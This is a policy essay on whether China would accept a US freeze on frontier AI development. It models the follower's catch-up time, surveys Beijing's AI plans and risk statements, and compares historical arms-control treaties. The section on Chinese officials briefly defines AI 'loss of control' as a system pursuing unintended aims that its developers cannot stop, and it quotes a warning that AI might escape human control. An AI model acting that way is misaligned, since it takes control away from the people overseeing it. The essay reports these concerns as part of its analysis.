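A Chinese company can't distill a model that its American owner keeps to itself. It also can't get all of a model's reasoning ability from answers alone, because developers build much of that ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. To get the rest, the company would need the compute and the practice tasks to do that training itself.

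### The restrictions of late 2026

By November 2026, American companies and the US government were closing several of these channels. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

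Unnamed people gave Reuters more specific accounts, published in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The new rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

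A company that releases models less often has a longer average lag, even if each model is no further behind at release. Suppose its models are five months behind when they appear. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows to eleven months just before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every year, its lag grows to seventeen months and averages eleven. China's lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

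China may also find ways around the restrictions. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the company's own research has made up for some of what it lost. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which may not happen.

### Why past lags may mislead

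In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining results of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, suggesting that the frontier had started to move much faster (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

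METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A follower's lag may not reflect an acceleration like this for months. Suppose a follower was six months behind in February and kept improving at the old rate. By August it would reach the level the leader had in February, so its lag would still be six months, but the gap in loss would have grown about sevenfold, from 0.011 to 0.078. The lag would begin to rise only after August, reaching about eleven months by the following February. Chinese models tested in the summer of 2026 could therefore have shown the same lag as before whether or not they were keeping up.

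There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the loss data. Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. That omission is large, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

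The acceleration might also be temporary. A commentator on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the follower faces a single large jump and might eventually catch up. If the faster rate lasts, the gap will keep growing.

Epoch's capability index, which many estimates of the Chinese lag rely on, shows no matching break in its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute the mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. Until someone settles this, a Chinese negotiator can't tell whether a lag of five or six months represents the same gap in capability as it did a year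 ago.

### Reaching a leader that has stopped

Gan derives the catch-up time from a simple rule. Once the leader stops, the follower closes

a + δG

of the gap each month. Here G is the remaining capability gap, *a* is the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes in a month.

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after *t* months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

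The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀/a

The number *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, the follower is getting four times as much from diffusion.

To compare this with the calendar lag, suppose the follower had been keeping pace. Both countries were then advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

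(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that relies almost entirely on its own research has a ratio close to 1, so it catches up in a time about equal to its lag. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

In the earlier example, the gap was 12 points and the follower gained 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion, so *u* is 4.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap, in points | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
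|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.4 |

### What a twelve-month catch-up implies

Gan also calculates *u* from the catch-up time. If a follower with a six-month lag needs 12 months to catch up, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u ÷ (1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress. The table adds lags of four and eight months, and its last column shows how long the follower would take to catch up if all diffusion ended when the leader stopped.

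| Calendar lag | Catch-up time ÷ lag | *u* | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag also makes the least progress on its own. If China is only four months behind but would still need a year to catch up, nearly all of its progress must come from the leader. The last column assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up, so it probably overstates the delay. In Gan's full model, research accelerates as chips accumulate and AI models improve, and diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

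All of this depends on the 12-month estimate, which is only the AI Futures Project's judgement. For a follower with a six-month lag, diffusion would supply about 45 percent of its progress if it would need 8 months instead, and 94 percent if it would need 18.

The difference matters a good deal to Beijing's choice between racing and accepting a freeze. At 80 percent, China has little prospect of overtaking by racing, because diffusion can bring it only as far as the frontier, so a freeze that left diffusion channels open would look attractive. A freeze that closed them would keep China behind for more than two years at its present rate of research. At 45 percent, China could do much more without American help and would have more reason to race.

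Gan's split also differs from tilmanr and Schaeffer's. A Chinese experiment on smuggled Nvidia chips counts as China's own research in Gan's model but as US-derived in theirs. If Washington stopped the smuggling, *a* would fall even with no change in the flow of ideas.

### A leader that slows down

If the leader keeps advancing at ν points a month, the gap changes by ν − a − δG. It settles where these forces balance, at

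G* = (ν − a) ÷ δ

If the leader in the example halves its speed to 1 point a month, the gap shrinks from 12 points towards 4.5, and the leader stays ahead indefinitely. But its lead can still become much less useful, because if the leader later stopped altogether, the follower would need only about seven months to catch up, instead of twelve.

The follower overtakes the leader only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research does. If the leader advanced 0.2 points a month and the follower 0.4, the leader would lose its lead after about sixteen and a half months, unless it reached the end of the race first.

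This lets the leader slow down more than Amodei's rule does. Under that rule, a country with a six-month lead can spend eighteen months on twelve months of work, which holds if the follower keeps moving at full speed. In the example, both countries would then reach 124 points after eighteen months. But if four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the follower slows down too, and the leader would still be more than seven points ahead.

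In Gan's full model, the leader can cut capability research from half of its compute to about 0.86 percent and still keep its lead. At the same capability, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the follower's speed with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute. If the leader puts 0.5 percent of its compute into capability research and a quarter into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 5 percent is well above the 0.86 percent threshold, although the follower's catch-up time would fall as low as 4.5 months.

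The formula also shows that the gap can grow a lot in the long run while the lag barely changes. If the leader doubled its speed from 2 points a month to 4 and the follower's own research stayed the same, the gap would eventually grow from 12 points to 27, but the lag would rise only from 6 months to about 6.8. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need about 17 months to catch up.

### Slowing diffusion

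Washington could lengthen the catch-up time by restricting chips, which slows the follower's own research, or by preventing theft and distillation, which slows diffusion. Gan shows that a small percentage cut in own research lengthens the catch-up time by the same percentage of the calendar lag, while a small cut in diffusion lengthens it by the same percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still twelve, cutting diffusion would add twice as much time as cutting own research.

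In Gan's full model, large cuts to diffusion or to the follower's own research delay catch-up only modestly. Halving diffusion when the leader stops raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. Even halved diffusion closes much of the gap early on, and the follower's own research contributes more later.

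Restrictions delay the follower's catch-up much more if they begin well before a freeze. If diffusion halves while both countries in the example are still racing, the gap grows towards 24 points, twice its original size. After about ten months, the follower's lag passes nine months. If the leader stopped once the gap had reached 24 points, the follower would need about two years to catch up.

China therefore has a reason to sign a freeze before the new restrictions take full effect, and the United States has a reason to wait until then.

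### Data that would test these estimates

No leading country has ever stopped, so nobody has observed a catch-up time directly. OpenAI's pretraining record is a partial substitute. The pretraining loss of its models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so followers had a nearly stationary target for almost three years. Many Chinese models are free to download in their pretrained form, so OpenAI could test them and its own models on the same code. It would have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If the Chinese models closed most of the gap quickly and then slowed down, the result would support Gan's rule. If they closed it at a steady rate, that would suggest their own research mattered more. The test would cover only one company's progress in one stage of training.

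The clampdown on distillation could help measure δ. If diffusion supplies most of China's progress, Chinese models should fall noticeably behind during 2027, and the companies that relied most on American outputs should slow the most. The rule on overseas data centres took effect at about the same time, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. Comparing companies might help, because Moonshot seems to depend heavily on rented compute, while the safeguards against distillation had already delayed Z.ai.

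Developers could also train two versions of a model with the same compute, one with outputs from American models in its training data and one without, and test both on private questions. Chinese companies may well have done this already. Beijing would learn more about its position under a freeze from their results than from any published index, and it would have little reason to share those results with Washington.

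## What China's leaders appear to want from AI and to fear

Whether a freeze looks like a good deal to Beijing depends on how much it values having the strongest AI and how dangerous it thinks a race would be. In the earlier bargaining example, the plain freeze gives the follower 0.3 of all control, compared with the 0.4 it expects from racing, and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If costs are equal, a government that values full control four times as much as survival should sign only if racing adds at least 14 percentage points of risk, but the threshold falls to just over two points for a government that values survival four times as much as full control.

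Most of the public evidence about Beijing's priorities consists of plans, speeches and official summaries of speeches, all of which are easy to produce. Spending, rules that hurt Chinese companies and offers that Beijing turned down are better evidence, but there is much less of it.

### Spreading AI through the economy

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for AI Plus, a programme to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government (State Council, 2025). It set a target of more than 70 percent "penetration" for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Smart devices include phones, computers and cars with AI built in, so China might get close to these targets as people replace their old phones. The State Council also wants open-source models to thrive,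 and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them.

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, continues in this direction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier research, while the new one focuses on putting it to productive use. The head of China's planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) a year by 2030. Yet the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well.

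Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he says they care more about other races, including those for cheaper models, faster adoption and robots. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and developers download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones.

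A freeze would not affect most of this. The main exceptions are robotics and science. Robots are a priority for a new $138 billion state venture fund, and AI Plus calls for large scientific models. Beijing would give up much more under a freeze that covered these than under one limited to the most capable general models.

But a government that mainly wants AI adoption might not be eager to sign a freeze. It would give up little, but it would also gain little unless it worried about what the Americans would build next.

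### Overtaking the United States

In April 2025 Xi also told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for China to face its shortcomings and master advanced chips. In the same speech, he said AI development should be "strongly oriented toward applications".

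Specialists disagree about which part of the speech matters more. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the researcher Kristy Loke argues that China thinks it can win through adoption without reaching AGI first. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and sums up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that the official summary never mentions AGI or even large language models, and that the expert who briefed the Politburo specialised in computer vision.

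Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he treats Xi's remark about shortcomings as a rare admission of weakness from a government trying to catch up and then pull ahead. Chhabra was asking for tighter chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the policy documents cannot rule out his view that Beijing is promoting adoption because it is behind at the frontier and is using the strengths it has.

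Chan partly agrees, since he lists shortages of compute and capital among the reasons for China's approach. A government that could not get enough chips would probably emphasise adoption whatever it really wanted. If adoption is Beijing's second choice, its ambitions could grow as its chip supply improves, and a freeze that also ended export controls might encourage those ambitions.

The Five-Year Plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Concordia AI considers this wording deliberately cautious because it implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route. The Chinese term translated as "AGI" also does not necessarily mean what Americans mean by it. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a world leader in AI and other technologies.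 Chan associates that phrase mainly with breaking through American controls on chips. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems.

Nvidia's H200 chips are a better test, because Beijing had something to lose. In May 2026, researchers at Fudan University wrote that Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The full 750,000 would increase China's stock of AI compute by about a third. None had arrived when they wrote. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy them. The researchers put more blame on American conditions, which included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States, where China feared someone might tamper with the chips.

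Even so, a government convinced that the next two years would decide the AI contest would probably have accepted those conditions. Beijing seems to be preparing for a longer contest, in which depending on American chips would be a weakness. Chinese AI companies are less patient. Some openly aim for AGI, and they have worked hard to smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

The evidence fits a government that is focused on AI adoption for now and is building a chip industry that would let it try to overtake the United States later. But AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan came out before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so they may not reflect what Chinese leaders want now.

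### What officials say about the danger

Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI more than they used to. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in a speech at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He did not name any particular risk, but he called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented.

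Xi was more specific in 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reports that he spoke publicly of AI "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI. American researchers usually use it to mean that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop it. Xi's meaning is less clear. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", and they sometimes mean that the Party should control its output, that it should be secure against hackers, or that it should not depend on foreign technology.

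Xi's call in Shenzhen in November to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of the official Chinese account, has the same problem. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) records him saying nearly the same thing on arriving at the White House in September, and China's industry minister had used similar words in March. This is now standard official language, so using it after a summit does not show that Xi had become more worried. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may become, provided people stay in charge of it.

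When officials do give examples, the dangers are usually more ordinary. The Five-Year Plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as dangers, although it repeatedly discusses AI's effect on jobs.

### Chinese scientists

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, backed something closer to a freeze than anything Chinese officials have proposed. He signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

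Zeng also led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University that warns of risks to international security "and even human survival". They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an event organised by China's main AI regulator, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The regulator evidently tolerates such warnings, but the leadership may not believe them.

Scientists may have had some influence on official language. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DigiChina that Xi's description of AI as a "public good" came from international statements such as one that Chinese and Western scientists made in Venice in 2024. But the scientists had called AI safety a global public good, while Xi applied the phrase to AI itself.

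### The response to Mythos

Chinese officials' most concrete reported fear has been that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, to attack China's economy. Unnamed sources described this fear before Xi and Trump's September summit, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Chinese banks cannot use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, because Anthropic bars customers in China and companies that Chinese entities control.

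In June a Tsinghua research centre helped to organise a seminar on the threat Mythos poses to finance. Nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended (Trivium China, *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance*, 2026). In July a security platform run by the industry ministry warned of a possible backdoor in Claude Code, another Anthropic product (MLex, *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026). Later that summer, The Next Web reported that Beijing was drawing up a response to Mythos but had not yet acted.

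This is fear of American power more than fear of AI, and it gives China reasons both to sign a freeze and to refuse one. A freeze would prevent a stronger successor to Mythos, but the United States would keep Mythos. In a race, each new American ability might leave China exposed for four to seven months, the lag in hacking ability that British testers measured. Under a strict freeze, China could remain exposed to the existing abilities until the agreement ended. Washington could reduce this problem by telling China about the flaws Mythos finds in software that both countries use. American spies would lose some opportunities, but this would be a much smaller concession than sharing the model.

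### What Beijing has done about safety

China has backed its words with some regulation. It added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Its main AI standards body set up a safety group, and a state-backed laboratory began testing for frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Officials are also working on standards for AI agents, including limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

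These measures take officials some time and cost companies some money, but none of them limits how capable a model may be. Beijing does restrict AI when it is worried enough. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a ban that presumably lost Chinese companies some customers. The government has not imposed a comparable restriction on training frontier models, but neither has Washington, so this does not show that Chinese leaders are less worried than American ones.

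Beijing's support for open models suggests that it does not yet see much danger in them. Once a company publishes a model, nobody can recall it, and criminals can remove its safeguards. Premier Li Qiang nevertheless praised China's open models in March and promised to support the developers who work on them. Chinese models were well behind Mythos in hacking, so officials may have thought they could wait.

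### How decisive a lead of several months would be

A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage before the follower catches up. How long that takes depends on what the leader is trying to do. Hackers might make use of a new model within weeks, but a navy needs years to build ships, however good its design software is.

The best argument that a short lead could be decisive is that AI might widen it by speeding up research. Suppose research speed doubles every six months and the follower stays six months behind. The leader starts out ahead by about four months of progress, measured at its initial research speed. Two years later, it is ahead by 69 months of progress at that same speed. Triolo thinks Chinese leaders increasingly suspect that the United States hopes to reach AGI first and use the advantage against them.

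In practice, research may not accelerate so smoothly, because experiments need chips and take time. The United States has also led by four to fourteen months since 2023 without gaining any obvious power to dictate terms to China. This is weak evidence that short leads aren't decisive, because earlier models could do much less research on their own.

Chhabra, who argues for a larger American lead, thinks American military and economic leadership may depend on winning at the frontier. But he says America could get ahead in models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government are slow to use them. By his figures, China has more than twice America's manufacturing and defence industrial base and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity, so he concedes that China is potentially far better placed to exploit powerful AI.

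Wider adoption could make up for moderately worse models. If American models did 50 percent more useful work than Chinese ones, but American companies used AI for only half of the suitable tasks and Chinese companies for 90 percent, China would get 20 percent more out of AI. These numbers are invented, and China may not get close to 90 percent. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati warns that Beijing's enthusiasm does not guarantee success. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because an AI agent that can do a whole job needs less help from the company that installs it.

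Cyber defence could shorten the period in which a lead in AI is useful. Defenders with weaker models will miss some flaws, but they can fix many of the ones attackers would otherwise use, and disconnect important systems from the internet. At China's annual political meetings in March, the heads of two large security companies and a delegate from China Telecom warned about AI-assisted attacks and called for using AI to defend against them. One of the executives, Qi Xiangdong, also said AI might escape human control.

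If a short lead is not decisive, China loses little by being second, but it also loses little by letting the Americans continue. If a short lead is decisive, the Chinese government has a strong reason to want a freeze if it expects to lose and to refuse one if it expects to win.

### What would reveal Beijing's beliefs

Outsiders do not know what Xi privately believes about AI. His published remarks are edited summaries, and he has reasons both to understate and to overstate his concern. Admitting to great fear would weaken China's position in negotiations, but expressing some concern helps China present itself as a responsible power. Private meetings may reveal a little more. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China that spring to discuss loss of control with people there. But even a frank specialist may not know what the leadership thinks.

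Beijing would give a clearer sign of its priorities if it bought large numbers of H200s on American terms, or took scarce chips from several companies to supply one national AGI project. Either decision would suggest that frontier AI had become more important to it than self-reliance or adoption. Loke observed in 2025 that the government had chosen not to concentrate its resources on a few AGI companies.

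Fear of AI would be harder to identify. Beijing might stop companies from publishing their best models because it feared misuse, or because it no longer wanted Americans to copy Chinese methods. Letting foreign inspectors test those models before release would be stronger evidence of fear, since it would expose Chinese secrets. The clearest sign would be an order to delay a Chinese model that was about to overtake the best American one, because Beijing would be giving up a chance to lead in order to avoid the danger.

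## What weaker powers accepted and refused in past arms control

Beijing's plans and speeches are very ambiguous, so this section looks at how other governments responded when a rival asked them to stop while they were behind. For each case, it covers what the weaker state was behind in, whether it expected the gap to widen or narrow, what the other side offered, and how long the arrangement lasted.

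### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and battle cruisers for ten years. The United States and Britain would keep equal fleets, and Japan's would be 60 percent as large, a ratio of 5:5:3. Hughes presented this as a freeze. In a State Department telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he described the alternatives as "either competition in production or stopping where we are".

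Japan and the United States disagreed about their current relative naval strength. Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships and concluded that Japan's strength was nearer 50 percent of America's than 60. The Japanese delegation put it at 70.5 percent, according to Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) in 1914-1918-online, apparently by counting only ships already afloat. Negotiators of an AI freeze could similarly disagree about whether to count models that American companies have trained but not released.

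Japan's navy believed it needed a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made a similar calculation, so they insisted on 60 percent. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allows the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, which is 60 percent. Seventy percent would have been 367,500 tons, so the dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

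Japan accepted the lower figure mainly because it expected to lose a race. Its naval budget had grown more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921 and had reached almost a third of government spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, had championed the build-up but admitted that "we cannot proceed at the current pace". He also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

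In return, Kato got Article XIX, in which the three powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without a strong base nearby. Hughes gave up very little, because he thought Congress would never pay for those bases in peacetime. An AI negotiator should look for similar concessions, which the leader can easily make and the follower values highly. Telling China about the software flaws that Mythos finds might be one.

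Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, and they began to challenge it openly in 1930. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. In his note, Ambassador Saito asked for "the discontinuance of the ratio system" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). A Japanese statement called for a common upper limit instead (Papers Past's *Full Security*), and Saito said Japan would discard half its navy to get one (Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*). Washington and London refused to replace the ratio with a common limit.

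The ratio had lasted almost fifteen years from signing. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was prime minister during most of the conference and later finance minister, still accepted the economic argument for it in the 1930s, that Japan could not afford a naval race. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

### The 1972 missile freeze

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), is the closest historical equivalent to an AI freeze between two rivals. For five years, neither superpower could start building new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and both accepted ceilings on submarine missiles (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement*, 2021).

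| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers (no limit) | About 450 | About 190 |

Any submarine launchers above the 1972 level had to replace older missiles, so the totals stayed at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38 percent more. The United States was ahead in bombers and in warheads, because it had begun fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement limited neither bombers nor warheads.

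*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which a private archive attributes to Henry Kissinger's office, gives the American reasoning for the agreement. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and could not compete in numbers until 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. Even with no new land-based missiles, that would have raised the Soviet lead in launchers from 38 percent to at least 53 percent. Kissinger's staff wanted critics to compare the agreement with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement". A follower considering a freeze makes the same comparison when it weighs its share under the freeze against its share from racing.

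That argument depended on the forecast being right. The notes concede that the Soviets might not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway, and a US intelligence estimate from about late 1972, posted by The Black Vault, concluded that their large-scale deployments had ended. William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, complained to the Senate that the agreement's defenders compared it with the levels they presumed for five years ahead and ignored how far the balance had already shifted since the talks began (testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). Anyone who tried to persuade Beijing to accept a freeze by forecasting a wider gap would meet the same objection.

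The Soviet Union trailed the United States in developing missiles with multiple warheads, and it refused to freeze that gap. Washington proposed banning tests and deployment, which would have left the Soviets with an untested weapon. Moscow rejected on-site inspections and proposed banning production and deployment instead, which would have let it carry out its tests. Historians have doubted that either offer was serious. The negotiators left multiple warheads out of the agreement, and the Soviets tested their first multiple-warhead missile in 1973.

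The chief Soviet negotiator said the submarine terms only partly made up for the strategic advantage the Americans had from bases abroad and allies with submarines of their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces his statement and the American rejection of it.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in missile payload while leaving the Soviets free to add warheads, according to a State Department record. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked that no future treaty limit American forces to levels below Soviet ones. *The Jackson Amendment* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2009) recounts the episode. In 1974 the two governments agreed in principle on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side.

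The unequal numbers did very little military harm to the United States. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record President Nixon asking some months later whether the agreement was stopping the country from doing anything it should be doing, and Admiral Thomas Moorer answering no. Yet the Senate had taken less than four months to demand equality. China has no equivalent of the Senate, but its leaders could still find a visibly unequal AI agreement hard to defend, even if their own specialists thought it harmless.

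### States that gave up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the most unequal agreement, has also lasted the longest. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires every other member to do without nuclear weapons. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

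Most non-nuclear states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty renounced weapons they could not have built or did not want. Sweden, West Germany and Japan joined even though they could have built a bomb. Sweden had spent years studying how to make one, and the other two had the industry and the scientists. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, while Sweden had largely concluded that a bomb would make it less safe. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had dangerous neighbours and less reliable protectors, stayed out of the treaty, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

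Ukraine's experience will worry any state offered promises as compensation. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. In return it received reactor fuel, money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel and money proved more reliable than the assurances, since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, however, so it may have given up less than it seemed to.

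### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission, proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work in every country. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each following a further step in international control (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). It would eliminate the arsenal once the authority could prevent anyone else from building a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

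The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists his plan as the last of seven proposals for international control since July 1944. Neither side changed its position, and on 31 December the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted for Baruch's plan.

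By then Stalin's own crash programme to build an atomic bomb was sixteen months old. Gromyko, quoted in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first Soviet test came in August 1949.

The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan is an awkward precedent for supporters of an AI freeze, because the plan offered the weaker power more than a freeze would. It would eventually have left neither country with bombs, whereas a freeze would leave the United States with the better models. But the Soviets would have had to trust an authority in which America's friends had the most votes, and American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

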